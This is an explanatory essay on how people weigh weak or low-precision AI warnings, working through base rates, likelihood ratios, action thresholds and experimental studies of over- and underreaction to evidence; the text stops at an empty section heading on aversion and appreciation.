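# How much weight people give to weak AI warnings, and how such warnings should be presented

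## How much should a weak AI warning count?

An AI warning is a message from a machine that a case may have a certain problem. For example, hospital software marks a scan that may show a tumour, or a bank's system holds back a payment that may be fraudulent. A person then decides what to do. Many of these systems give warnings that are true less than half the time. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) remark in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* that this is the more common kind of alarm in real settings.

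Experiments give mixed evidence on whether people give weak AI warnings too much weight. Judging this requires a standard for how much weight a warning deserves. Probability theory provides an old and little-disputed one, but it is easy to misapply, so the numbers are worth working through slowly.

### Why a good detector can be wrong most of the time

The base rate is the share of cases that have the problem, before anyone has seen a warning (here called a flag). If 100 of 10,000 cases have the problem, the base rate is 1%. The AI's sensitivity, or true-positive rate, is the share of problem cases that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of clean cases that it flags.

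Flag A, an invented example, has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%. Among 10,000 cases, 100 of which have the problem, it correctly flags 90 and wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 clean ones. So 90 of the 585 flagged cases, or 15.4%, have the problem. This share is called the positive predictive value (PPV), or precision in machine-learning papers. More than five in six flags are false, even though the detector has no defect, because there are so many clean cases that a small error rate among them produces far more false flags than true ones.

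Manzey's team notes that any alarm can have a very low positive predictive value (PPV) when faults are rare, even with a high hit rate and a low false-alarm rate. In their experiments, they varied how often faults occurred to give participants alarms with PPVs from 0.1 to 0.9.

*Measuring people's covariational reasoning in Bayesian situations* (Steib, Krauss and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a police officer who tests drivers for alcohol. Early on New Year's Day, the officer notices that positive results seem more trustworthy than usual. The device hasn't changed, but more drivers are drunk, so more of the positives are true. In the paper's example, 100 of the 1,000 drivers tested on an ordinary day are drunk. The device correctly flags 90 of them and wrongly flags 450 of the 900 sober drivers, so 90 of the 540 positives are true, a PPV of 16.7%. People find this calculation very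 hard. In a meta-analysis that the paper cites, 4% of participants solved such problems correctly when given percentages, and up to 24% did when given the same information as counts of people.

### Strength is a different property

A PPV depends on both how common the problem is and how good the flag is as evidence. The likelihood ratio measures only the strength of the evidence. It is the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate, which gives how many times more likely the flag is when the problem is present than when it is absent. For flag A it is 90 divided by 5, or 18. *The reproducibility of research and the misinterpretation of p-values* describes the likelihood ratio as the part of Bayes' theorem that represents the evidence from the experiment itself, and the same holds for a flag.

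Bayes' rule is simplest in odds. The odds of something are its probability divided by the probability of its opposite, so a probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. To update, multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio. Flag A turns 1 to 99 into 18 to 99, which is 15.4% again. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

log-odds after the flag = log-odds before the flag + log(likelihood ratio)

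*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) uses this form and defines signal strength as the absolute value of the last term. A strength of zero means that the flag is equally likely either way and should not change belief. With natural logarithms, flag A has a strength of 2.89. In log form, a given flag adds the same amount wherever belief starts, so people who began with different opinions can be compared.

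Flag B has a sensitivity of 55% and a false-positive rate of 45%, which give it a likelihood ratio of 1.22 and a strength of 0.20. Someone who thought a problem was 50% likely should move to 55%, and someone who started at 1% should move to 1.2%. In the same 10,000 cases, flag B marks 55 real problems and 4,455 clean cases.

The table compares both flags with the breathalyser and an AI reading of electrocardiograms. *AI-Assisted ECG diagnostics* gives a sensitivity of 79% and a false-positive rate of 20.5% for the AI reading. The PPVs follow from Bayes' rule, assuming the error rates stay the same as the base rate changes.

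| | Likelihood ratio | Signal strength | PPV at a 1% base rate | PPV at 10% | PPV at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag A | 18 | 2.89 | 15.4% | 66.7% | 94.7% |
| AI electrocardiogram | 3.85 | 1.35 | 3.7% | 30.0% | 79.4% |
| Breathalyser | 1.8 | 0.59 | 1.8% | 16.7% | 64.3% |
| Flag B | 1.22 | 0.20 | 1.2% | 12.0% | 55.0% |

Flag A at a base rate of 1% and the breathalyser at 10% have almost the same PPV, although flag A's likelihood ratio is ten times as large. Flag A raises the probability from 1% to 15.4%, and the breathalyser raises it from 10% to 16.7%. Someone told only that "about one in six of these warnings is true" cannot tell which situation they are in.

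A low-precision flag is different from a weak one, because low precision means a low PPV and weakness means a likelihood ratio close to one. Flag A, on a rare problem, is low-precision but strong, while flag B, on a problem with an even chance of being present, is weak but right more often than wrong. Medicine has rough bands for likelihood ratios. According to *Logistic regression and other statistical tools in diagnostic biomarker studies*, a ratio above 10 usually counts as a "large and often conclusive" increase in the likelihood of disease, and one between 1 and 2 as a minimal increase. Flag A falls in the top band and flag B in the bottom one. However, "conclusive" is an odd description of a flag with a PPV of 15.4%, and the bands make most sense for a problem that was already plausible before the flag.

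For the Bayes' rule calculation to be correct, the flag must also bring evidence that the person does not already have. This matters a good deal when the person has looked at the case too. Suppose an auditor notices an odd date on an invoice and rightly raises their estimate from 1% to 15.4%. If the same date then triggers a flag, the flag should add nothing, however good its record over all invoices. An auditor who treats the flag as a separate finding and multiplies the odds by 18 again ends up at 77%.

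*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models this mistake, which economists call correlation neglect, mathematically. In the model, the benefit of AI advice equals the value of what the AI adds to the person's own information, minus a penalty for combining the two imperfectly. Even an imperfect reasoner gains when the two sets of information overlap little, but with moderate overlap a weak AI can leave decisions worse than no AI at all, because the harm from double counting exceeds the benefit of the little information the AI adds. These results describe an idealised decision-maker, and data are needed to show how often real reviewers are harmed in this way. But the results do establish that the right likelihood ratio is the one given everything the person already knows.

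### What the AI's stated confidence adds

Language models can attach a probability to a warning, such as a 30% chance that a line of code contains a bug. A person can take that number at face value only if the system is calibrated, meaning that about 30% of the cases it rates at 30% turn out to have the problem. The number doesn't measure the warning's strength, and without further evidence it can't be treated as the warning's PPV either.

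AI systems differ widely in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models of the 2024–25 generation on several sets of questions. Their stated confidence averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones. In one task, the models guessed a person's age at death from sex and current age, then gave the probability that the guess was within a certain margin. On the hardest version, with a margin of one year, they gave an average probability of 34.2%, while the figure from life tables was 9.6%. A low stated confidence can therefore still be much too high. The models were also overconfident that ready-made answers were correct when asked to rate a set in which about half were fabricated. A system that makes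 this error when flagging bad answers will understate the chance that an answer is wrong, so its warnings will be too weak.

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 somewhat newer models and found large differences between them. It scored each model by the squared gap between its stated probability and the outcome, averaged over 200 multiple-choice questions, so lower is better. A guesser who always states 25% on four-option questions scores 0.1875 on average, and five of the 15 models did worse than that. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, and nearly all its stated probabilities were either around 25% or above 80%. ffrench-Constant and colleagues stress that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, but the top two models' scores both round to 0.103, so that contrast is weak evidence. The spread across all 15 models is much better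 evidence that a user cannot assume a model is calibrated. Both tests measured models' confidence in their answers to set questions, and a system that screens real cases could do better or worse.

A poorly calibrated score can still be useful. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, ran an online experiment in which people judged whether statements were true with the help of an AI's probability estimate. They sorted GPT-4o's raw scores into 200 bins, calculated the share of true statements in each bin, and showed participants that share instead of the raw score. Anyone with a record of past cases and their outcomes can do something similar. Without a record, there is no good way to know how often the events that a particular system scores at 30% actually happen.

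Calibration does not make a number informative, either. If 1% of the cases in a pool have a problem, a system that gave every case a probability of 1% would be perfectly calibrated but would add no information about any particular case. The strength of the evidence depends on how far the stated probability is from the base rate. In the fact-checking experiment, 65.4% of the statements were true, so an AI assessment of 50%, which looks neutral, was evidence against the statement, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.53. Likewise, a calibrated 15% is a strong warning about a problem that affects 1% of cases, but no warning about a problem that affects 15%.

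### When a doubtful flag is worth acting on

How likely a problem is and what to do about it are separate questions. Suppose that missing a problem is 20 times as bad as having to do a check, and that a check always finds the problem in time to avoid the loss. If the probability of a problem is p, checking is worthwhile when 20p is greater than 1, which means when p is above 5%.

At 15.4%, a case with flag A is well above the threshold for checking. Checking all 585 flagged cases costs 585, and the ten problems that flag A misses cost another 200, for a total of 785. Checking nothing costs 2,000, and checking all 10,000 cases costs 10,000. Following up every flag A is therefore the best of these policies, even though more than five in six flagged cases are clean. At the same base rate, following up every flag B costs 4,510 in checks and 900 in missed problems, far more than checking nothing.

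The general rule comes from medicine, where Pauker and Kassirer derived it for deciding whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the rule as treating when the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. A benefit of 20 and a harm of 1 give a threshold of 4.8%. The threshold in the checking example is 5% because the check also does 1 unit of harm when there is a problem, which reduces the net benefit to 19.

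Thresholds vary widely with the stakes. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria, which doctors may treat even when it is not very probable, with chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion, where they want to be nearly certain. Thresholds also vary with the person. Djulbegovic and colleagues note that the classic formula's thresholds have seemed implausibly far from those doctors use in practice. One of their remedies is to let the decision-maker weigh harms and benefits differently. In the checking example, a reviewer who minds a needless check twice as much should act only when the probability is above about 9.5%.

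A weak flag should change what someone does only if their belief was already just below the threshold for acting. With a threshold of 5%, flag B should change the decision of someone who started between about 4.1% and 5%. Flag A should change it for anyone who started between about 0.3% and 5%. Outside those ranges, the right action is the same with or without the flag.

Behaviour is therefore a poor guide to belief. Two people may both believe exactly what Bayes' rule prescribes, yet one checks hundreds of clean cases because of a flag while the other ignores it because they have better uses for the time. Manzey and colleagues explain that strict cost-benefit reasoning would make people respond to every alarm of a given kind or to none. How people actually respond to alarms of different PPV is an empirical question. To show that people overweight a flag, a researcher has to ask them for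 probabilities or know the costs as they see them.

### Overweighting and crowding out

Given a person's probabilities before and after seeing a flag, the flag's evidential weight is the change in log-odds it causes divided by the change that Bayes' rule prescribes. Augenblick and colleagues multiply the last term of the log-odds formula by a corresponding factor to describe people who misjudge how strong a signal is. A weight of one is correct. A weight above one means the person overweights the flag (overinference), and a weight below one means they underweight it (underinference).

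Someone who moves from 50% to 60% on flag B, when the right answer was 55%, overshoots by only five points but has an evidential weight of 2.0. They have treated the flag as twice as strong as it is. Someone who moves from 1% to 5% on flag A has an evidential weight of 0.57. That person is underreacting, though they may feel suitably sceptical because the warning is probably false. The measure is unstable for very weak flags, because it divides by a number close to zero, and it is undefined for a flag that adds nothing to what the person knows. In those cases the plain change in log-odds is more useful.

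The calculation also needs the person's belief before the flag, because overinference and base-rate neglect (giving too little thought to how rare the problem is) can produce the same final answer. Suppose a reviewer puts the chance of a problem at 88.5% after flag A, when the right answer for the pool is 15.4%. If the reviewer's estimate was already 30% before the flag, they gave the flag a weight of exactly one, and the whole error comes from their starting estimate.

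Crowding out is a different kind of harm, in which the flag reduces the influence of a person's own evidence or the effort they put into gathering it. One reviewer might read a whole file, arrive at 10%, and then let flag B push the estimate to 30%. This reviewer gives the flag nearly seven times its proper weight, but has still read and used everything in the file. Another reviewer might see flag A, correctly move from 1% to 15.4%, and not open the file, which contains a document that would have cut the odds by a factor of 20 and brought the estimate below 1%. This reviewer gives the flag its proper weight (an evidential weight of one), and the estimate is reasonable given what they know, but they know less than they would have without the flag.

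The fact-checking experiment found the second pattern in real people, who also underweighted the AI's assessment. When participants saw that assessment, the share who said they had used an outside source fell from about 69% to 63%. Clicks on a search link fell from 42% of statements to 37%, and the time spent per statement fell from about 48 seconds to 45. In a model where the correct weight is one for each source, Agarwal and colleagues estimate that participants gave the AI's assessment a weight of 0.8 and their own information a weight of 1.6. For professional radiologists in an earlier study, the weights were 0.26 and 0.87.

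Putting in less effort can be reasonable, since a person who has good information from elsewhere has less reason to look for more. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the drop in effort in this experiment hardly changed the quality of participants' own information on average. The harm they could detect was concentrated on statements that the AI rated as probably false. Effort fell much less when the AI's assessment was uncertain. Participants saved about one second per statement for assessments between 25% and 75%, compared with seven seconds for assessments above 75%.

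## Do people overreact to weak evidence from any source?

If people give weak AI warnings too much weight, it may be because they overreact to weak evidence from any source, whether a hint from a colleague, a line in a newspaper or a single card from a deck. Psychologists and economists have studied this for decades using simple games of chance, in which the right answer can be calculated. For most of that time, they found that people changed their beliefs too little in response to evidence. *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases* (Benjamin, 2018) reviewed the field, and Augenblick and colleagues quote its conclusion that "underinference is by far the dominant direction of bias".

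Augenblick and colleagues noticed a gap in those data. In the classic experiment, there are two bags of poker chips, one mostly red and the other mostly blue. The participant sees one chip and judges which bag it came from. In every study in the review that used a single draw like this, the leading colour made up at least 60% of its bag, so none tested the weaker evidence that a more even mix would give.

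### A guess shaded toward the middle

People often know whether a piece of evidence should raise or lower their estimate without knowing by how much. Someone who knows that a warning makes a fault more likely, but has no idea how strong the warning is, can only react by some moderate amount. They will react by the same amount to every warning, so they will overreact to weak warnings and underreact to strong ones.

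Most people know a little more than that, and Augenblick and colleagues' model allows for it. In the model, a person correctly sees which way the signal points, then estimates its strength. The estimate is right on average and tends to be higher for stronger signals, but it contains error. Because the person knows the estimate is rough, they adjust it toward the strength they expected before looking closely. Suppose they expected a strength of 0.6 and always move their estimate halfway toward it. On average, they will treat a signal of strength 0.2 as if it were 0.4, and a signal of strength 3.0 as if it were 1.8. The paper proves that under these conditions there is exactly one switching point, with overinference below it and underinference above it. The result holds for any amount of adjustment, not just the ideal amount.

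If the logarithms of both the true strengths and the estimates follow a bell curve, the model reduces to a short formula:

perceived strength = k × S^β

Here S is the true strength, and β is the person's sensitivity to it. β equals the variance of log strength across signals, divided by that variance plus the variance of the person's errors. If the person makes no errors, β is one and perceived strength equals true strength. As the errors grow, β falls toward zero and all signals start to seem equally strong. The constant k depends mostly on the strength the person expected.

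In their first experiment, Augenblick and colleagues estimated k at 0.88 and β at 0.76, so perceived strength = 0.88 × S^0.76. A signal that should move someone from 50% to 55% has a strength of 0.20. Its perceived strength is 0.88 × 0.20^0.76 = 0.26, which corresponds to a belief of 56.5%. The table shows the same calculation for other signals, always starting from 50%.

| Belief the signal warrants | Belief under the fitted rule | Evidential weight | Error in percentage points |
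|---|---|---|---|
| 50.5% | 51.1% | 2.25 | +0.6 |
| 52% | 53.2% | 1.61 | +1.2 |
| 55% | 56.5% | 1.29 | +1.5 |
| 64% | 64% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 75% | 72.0% | 0.86 | −3.0 |
| 90% | 83.2% | 0.73 | −6.8 |
| 95.3% | 88.4% | 0.68 | −6.9 |

A person can greatly overweight a weak signal and still end up with a belief that is only slightly wrong. In the first row, the person more than doubles the strength of the signal and ends up 0.6 points too high. From a starting point of 50%, the rule predicts an overshoot of at most about 1.5 points, while the shortfall for strong signals reaches 7. So someone who sees flag B, the weak flag from the previous section, on a problem with an even chance of being present should end up about 1.5 points too high. That would change a decision only if the threshold for acting lay between the correct probability and the person's estimate.

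Small errors could still add up over many flags on one case. This concern is somewhat weaker because participants in the same experiment reacted less to several signals than to one signal of the same combined strength.

### Cards, basketball and betting markets

Study 1a, the source of that rule, ran in March 2021 with 500 online participants. A green deck held more spades than diamonds, and a purple deck the reverse. The computer picked a deck at random and showed one card from it, and the participant stated the probability that the card came from each deck. Better answers raised the chance of a $100 bonus for the few participants eligible for one. The decks held 337 or 1,665 cards, awkward numbers that kept people from reading off the answer. The leading suit made up between 50.5% and 95.3% of its deck, corresponding to strengths from 0.02 to 3.00.

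Nearly all participants adjusted their estimates in the right direction, and they adjusted more for stronger signals, but the increase was too small. They treated the weakest signals as more than twice as strong as they were and the strongest as about two-thirds as strong. Overreaction changed to underreaction when the most common suit made up about 64% of the deck. At two-thirds and above, the results matched those of older studies, so the finding adds evidence about weaker signals without contradicting the earlier work.

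People might feel obliged to change their answer after seeing a card, even if it is barely informative. Some rounds tested this by using two identical decks, which made the card uninformative. In those rounds, 96% of answers stayed at exactly 50%.

In Study 1b, in March 2024, another 500 people did a similar task with two, three or four decks, so the chance of the green deck before the draw was 1/2, 1/3 or 1/4. People again overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence, with the switch at about 68%. The fitted rule was 0.89 × S^0.61.

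People rarely get evidence in the form of a math problem about card decks, so for Study 2, in April 2024, Augenblick and colleagues tested 500 basketball fans. Each fan read a game situation, such as a one-point lead with a couple of minutes left in a quarter, along with the leading team's true chance of winning. The fans then learned whether a shot had gone in and gave a new probability, which the researchers compared with the figure from a public calculator based on past games. A basket late in the game is much stronger evidence about the winner than an early one. The fans gave first-quarter events about 1.6 times their proper weight and fourth-quarter events less than two-thirds of it, switching from overreaction to underreaction in the third quarter.

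Of the three studies, the basketball study is the closest to reading an AI flag, since nobody told the fans how strong each event was. It also shows that the switching point is not fixed. Its fitted rule, 0.40 × S^0.41, puts that point at a strength of about 0.21, which is far lower than with cards and almost exactly the strength of flag B. Under the three studies' rules, flag B would get a weight of about 1.3, 1.7 or 1.0. The studies differ in too many ways for a close comparison, but saying confidently that people overweight a flag of that strength would require data on that kind of flag.

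If rough estimates cause the shading, people with rougher estimates should show it more strongly, and in both card studies they did. The effect was larger in the early rounds and among people whose answers were more erratic. In Study 1a, it was also larger among people who did worse on a short test of whether they check their first intuition. People who said they were less certain of their answers also tended to show it more, though that estimate is less than two standard errors from zero. These results are mostly correlations, but they are in the direction the model predicts.

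Augenblick and colleagues also studied people with money at stake. They inferred probabilities from the prices of more than five million bets on about 260,000 sporting events, and of options on the S&P 500 share index from 1996 to 2018. No one knows the correct probability at each moment of a real match, so they relied on a property that all rational beliefs share. If the uncertainty of a belief p is defined as p(1 − p), the squared changes in a rational person's belief must, on average, add up to the fall in uncertainty. When a price goes from 50% to 53% and back, the squared changes add up to 0.0018, but uncertainty hasn't fallen. This could happen once by chance, but if it is typical of thousands of matches, traders are overreacting.

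In all five sports, prices moved too much early in the match, when news is weak evidence about the result, and too little later. Basketball prices switched around the end of the third quarter, close to where the fans in Study 2 switched. Option prices moved too much until roughly ten days before expiry. These results are useful support from outside the laboratory, but they cannot isolate the cause, because a price combines the views of many traders and other errors, including base-rate neglect, also produce too much movement.

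The model makes four assumptions, any of which can fail for an AI warning. It assumes that people pay attention to the signal, can easily see which way it points, form a reasonable estimate of its strength, and are at least partly aware that the estimate is imperfect. A flag that nobody reads has no effect. Direction can also be unclear, as with the AI assessments of 50% in the fact-checking experiment, which looked neutral but counted against a statement. When people are unsure of the direction, they react less, and the model then generally predicts underinference. Someone who wrongly believes that a detector is nearly infallible may overinfer from strong flags as well as weak ones.

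### Why rare problems need a different explanation

Flag A, the strong flag on a rare problem, should raise a belief from 1% to 15.4%. Its strength of 2.89 is far above the switching point, so the fitted rule reduces it to 1.97. Adding 1.97 to the log-odds of a 1% base rate gives a belief of about 7%. People would therefore underreact to flag A because of the same habit that makes them overreact to weak signals.

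Yet the complaint about warnings like flag A is usually that people take them for the truth. For that to happen, something must go wrong with the other half of the calculation, the base rate. A factor α can stand for the share of its proper weight that the base rate gets:

log-odds after the flag = α × log-odds before the flag + perceived strength

When α is one, the person's belief after the flag is the 7% above. When α is one half, the person treats a 1% base rate as about 9%, and their belief after the flag is about 42%, roughly six times too high. Overbelief in low-precision flags about rare problems would therefore come from base-rate neglect. Overinference from weak signals cannot explain it, because such a flag is often a strong signal.

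The value of one half is hypothetical, and Augenblick and colleagues measured much milder neglect. They estimated α at between 0.94 and 0.98 across Studies 1b and 2. At 0.94, the belief after flag A is about 9%, which is still too low. It exceeds 15.4% only when α is below about 0.8.

All of this extrapolates well beyond the card studies. Flag A's strength is within their range, but its 1% base rate is not, since the lowest chance they gave the green deck was 1/4. In log-odds, 1% is about four times as far from an even chance as 1/4 is. Base-rate neglect could well be worse at 1%. In Studies 1b and 2 it appeared for strong signals but not weak ones, and flag A is strong. Participants could also see the starting probability, whereas a reviewer may have to remember it. On the other hand, Augenblick and colleagues suspect that a probability people have learned from experience may work differently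 from one an experimenter gives them. A reviewer who has opened thousands of clean files may take better account of the base rate than someone who has just read it on a screen.

Some independent evidence suggests that base-rate neglect is the more robust of the two errors. In *Belief Bias Identification*, Gonzalez-Fernandez (2024) fitted a range of updating biases in a single model so that one would not be mistaken for another. Overinference then looked less common than it had before. The most common bias was the hot-hand fallacy, the belief that a run of similar outcomes will continue. Individuals differed greatly, and most of these biases averaged out across the group, but in an earlier summary of the work Gonzalez-Fernandez identified base-rate neglect as a persistent influence at the group level.

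### Extreme evidence, credible evidence and attention

An older theory also explains why people overreact in some settings and underreact in others, but it divides the evidence differently. Griffin and Tversky (2012), in *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence*, a reprint of a 1992 article, distinguish the "strength" of evidence, meaning how extreme it looks, from its "weight", meaning how much credence it deserves. In a letter of recommendation, strength is how warm the letter is and weight is how credible its writer is. Tversky (1990), in *Decision Under Conflict*, summarises the claim that people react strongly to the strength of evidence but not enough to its weight. They are therefore overconfident when evidence is striking but deserves little credence, and underconfident when it deserves credence but is not striking.

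Suppose one bag of chips is 60% red and 40% blue, the other is 60% blue and 40% red, and someone draws chips from one of them, putting each chip back. Drawing 4 reds in 5 draws is exactly as good evidence for the mostly red bag as drawing 16 reds in 29. Each sample has three more reds than blues, which warrants 77% confidence that the chips came from that bag. But 80% red looks like much stronger evidence than 55% red. In the experiments that Tversky describes, people overestimated the probability when the proportion was high and the sample small, and underestimated it when the proportion was moderate and the sample large.

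The same idea held for judgments about people. Participants predicted how they and someone they had just met would play in a series of prisoner's dilemma games, in which each player chooses whether to cooperate. They were clearly overconfident in their predictions about the stranger and slightly underconfident in those about themselves. Tversky's explanation is that a brief meeting can leave a vivid impression but provides far less evidence than people have about themselves.

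Griffin and Tversky's theory predicts that people will overweight an alarming message from a detector with a thin track record and underweight a mild one from a thoroughly tested detector. This differs from the prediction based on the card decks, which concerns only how strong the warning is overall. A warning can be weak because its content is mild or because its source is poor, and the theory gives a reason to expect overreaction mainly in the second case.

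Bastianello and Imas (2026), in *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, build this kind of difference into a model of limited attention. In their model, the strength of a signal depends on several features of the situation. For each feature, people start from a default based on experience and adjust it only as far as they attend to the real value. If they neglect a single feature, they show the familiar pattern of overreacting to weak signals and underreacting to strong ones. When several features interact, this pattern may not hold, and people may overreact to both weak and strong signals.

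In their experiments, participants saw a firm's profit for one month and judged whether the firm was good or bad. The strength of this signal depended on the size of the surprise in the figure and on how persistent profits were, meaning how much of one month's result carries over to the next. The more persistent the profits, the less one can learn about the firm from a single month. Slides from an earlier presentation, *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting* (2025), give a simplified formula for the signal's strength, e(1 − r) + (1 − r)²/2, where e is the surprise and r the persistence.

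Suppose persistence is 0.9, but the participant ignores it and assumes 0.6, the default that the slides report for this task. A surprise of 0.2 has a true strength of 0.025, but the participant treats it as 0.16. A surprise of 2 has a true strength of 0.205, but the participant treats it as 0.88. They overreact to both, and by five times as much to the larger one. Readers could make the same mistake with an AI's risk score if they attend to the score and forget how unreliable the system is. They would then overreact most to the highest scores.

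Bastianello and Imas drew participants' attention to persistence by asking them extra comprehension questions and requesting examples from their own lives. Participants became more sensitive to persistence but less sensitive to the size of the surprise.

Ba and colleagues, in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, reach similar conclusions from a model in which people have limited attention and calculate imprecisely. The model predicts overreaction when the setting is complex or the signal is noisy, and underreaction when the setting is simple and the signal is precise. Most real uses of AI warnings are closer to the complex or noisy case, which is a reason to take seriously the hypothesis that people overweight weak warnings, even though the errors in the card studies were small.

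Whether people underreact or overreact to evidence can depend on how a question is worded. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, Fan, Liang and Peng (2022) told participants about firms that were either good or bad. Share prices grew by an average of 100 a month in good firms and 0 in bad ones, so someone who is 70% sure that a firm is good should forecast growth of 70. Participants saw one month's growth, then judged the probability that the firm was good and forecast the next month's growth. Although both answers drew on the same information, 61% of the probability judgments showed underreaction and 24% showed overreaction, while 40% of the forecasts showed underreaction and 53% showed overreaction. About a fifth of the forecasts were exactly 100 after good news or exactly 0 after bad news, which would be right only if the firm's type were certain. When Fan and colleagues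 reworded the forecast question so that it resembled those figures less, the gap between the two kinds of answer disappeared. A reviewer might therefore judge the chance of fraud sensibly after a warning but overreact to the same warning when estimating the expected loss.

### When supporting evidence lowers belief

The errors described so far concern how far people shift their beliefs, but in some experiments people shift them in the wrong direction. After hearing weak evidence for a prediction, they think it less likely than they would with no evidence at all. Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman, psychologists who worked at Brown University, call this the weak evidence effect (Brown University, 2011).

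One of their experiments took place about a month before the American mid-term elections of 2010. *The ''Weak Evidence Effect''* (Scharfenberg, 2011) reports that 98 people took part. Some read only that elections for the House of Representatives were coming up. Others also read that Colorado's largest newspaper had endorsed a Republican candidate in a close race in the state. All of them then judged how likely the Republicans were to win the House. The average rating was 64.8 out of 100 without the endorsement and 56.3 with it, according to the psychologist Tania Lombrozo in NHPR's *Is Weak Evidence Better Than No Evidence?* A separate group had agreed that the endorsement favoured the Republicans. If the ratings are read as probabilities, the endorsement lowered the log-odds of a Republican win by 0.36, when it should have raised them slightly.

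In an interview with Good Morning America, Fernbach said this happens because people focus too much on the evidence they have just heard and leave out other facts. People who hear about the Colorado endorsement judge the whole election by it instead of considering the economy, the polls and the unpopular president, and one endorsement is a poor reason to expect a national victory. Focusing on weak evidence can therefore make people less confident in the conclusion it supports. If the same happened to a reviewer, a weak flag would draw attention away from the reviewer's own reasons for suspicion and make the case look more innocent than it did before.

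It can also be rational to believe a claim less after hearing weak evidence for it. Lombrozo describes a related finding, the faint praise effect, which Adam Harris, Adam Corner and Ulrike Hahn studied in 2013. When a referee says only that a job candidate has great taste in ties, readers reasonably think less of the candidate, because a referee who knew of anything better would presumably have mentioned it. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) applies similar social reasoning to persuasion. If a speaker who is trying to persuade offers only a weak argument, the listener can infer that there was no strong one.

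The two explanations have different implications for AI warnings. A screening system that flags every case above a cutoff does not select arguments, so a weak flag does not suggest that better evidence is missing. An assistant that supports its warning with one weak reason is more like the referee, and readers may reasonably discount the warning. If Fernbach's account is right, though, a flag with no reason attached could backfire too.

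It is unclear how common the effect is outside such experiments. The election study was small, and all five of the team's experiments required quick, intuitive judgments. In the card and basketball studies, with 500 people each, the vast majority adjusted their judgments in the right direction. But those tasks left little room for the effect. A participant who sees only one card, for example, has no other reasons to forget, unlike a reviewer who has already looked at the case.

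### Two doubtful warnings about the same rare problem

People also make mistakes when they combine two warnings. In *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, Piccione and Rubinstein (2024) ask readers to imagine a genetic trait that 1% of newborns have, and two independent tests for it. Of the babies who test positive on test A, 70% have the trait. Of those who test positive on test B, 20% do. The question is how likely a baby who tests positive on both is to have the trait.

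The answer is 98.3%. Each of these percentages is a PPV, so the base rate is already inside it. Multiplying the odds from the two tests would count the base rate twice, and the formula has to take it out once:

odds after both = odds after A × odds after B ÷ odds of the base rate

The odds are 70/30 × 20/80 ÷ 1/99, or 57.75 to 1. A test that lifts the probability from 1% to 20% has a likelihood ratio of nearly 25, but the result feels wrong because 20% sounds like a bad test. Piccione and Rubinstein call such signals weak. In the terms used here, test B is low-precision but strong, and slightly stronger than flag A.

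Piccione and Rubinstein asked students in New York and at the University of East Anglia versions of the question. In the main version, which described the trait only as affecting "a very small proportion" of newborns, 3% of 93 students gave a high enough answer. In two variants, with different percentages or a different story, 1% did. About 60% of students used one of four simple formulas. Some averaged the two percentages, which gives 45%, and others took the larger one. Some multiplied them, which gives 14%, less than either test implies on its own. The students got no reward for accuracy and typically spent under two minutes, so their answers reflect first intuitions more than careful work. But many of Piccione and Rubinstein's colleagues who know probability theory were also surprised by the correct answer.

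Averaging can make additional supporting evidence lower a belief, as in the election experiment. A student who sees only test A should say 70%, but a student who averages drops to 45% on learning that test B was also positive.

Ignoring the base rate also leads people to believe the pair of tests too little, whereas with flag A it leads them to believe a single flag too much. This is because, with the same two PPVs, the right answer is higher when the trait is rarer. If 20% of newborns had the trait, test B would tell us nothing and the answer would be 70%. At 1%, the answer is 98.3%.

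The same mistake can arise when one of the two signals is a person's own judgment. Piccione and Rubinstein describe two jurors who initially think the defendant has a 10% chance of being guilty. Each juror gets a private signal that is wrong 10% of the time, and each wants to convict only if the chance of guilt is at least 8 in 9 (about 89%). One signal of guilt raises the probability to 50%, and two raise it to 90%, enough to convict. But a juror who averages the two 50% estimates stays at 50% and will not convict. A reviewer who already has a suspicion and then sees a flag based on different evidence is in a similar position.

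## Does advice count for more when it comes from a machine?

A flag is a kind of advice, and a reviewer who has already looked at the case must decide how far to move toward it. Psychologists measure this with an experiment called the judge-advisor system. A participant, the judge, estimates some quantity, sees an adviser's estimate, and then gives a final answer. The weight of advice is the share of the distance to the advice that the judge moves:

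weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone guesses from a photograph that a man weighs 143 pounds, learns that an adviser said 163, and settles on 149. Their estimate moved 6 of the 20 pounds toward the adviser's, so the weight of advice is 0.3. A weight of zero would mean they ignored the advice, and a weight of one would mean they adopted it.

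People usually move 30–35% of the way toward another person's estimate, which is too little. If both people are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, the best estimate is halfway between theirs. Psychologists call this egocentric discounting. One explanation is that people know the reasons for their own estimate but not the reasons for the adviser's. Because people discount advice from anyone, researchers can't infer distrust of machines from the low weight people give a machine's advice unless they compare it with the weight given to a human adviser's.

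### Aversion and appreciation

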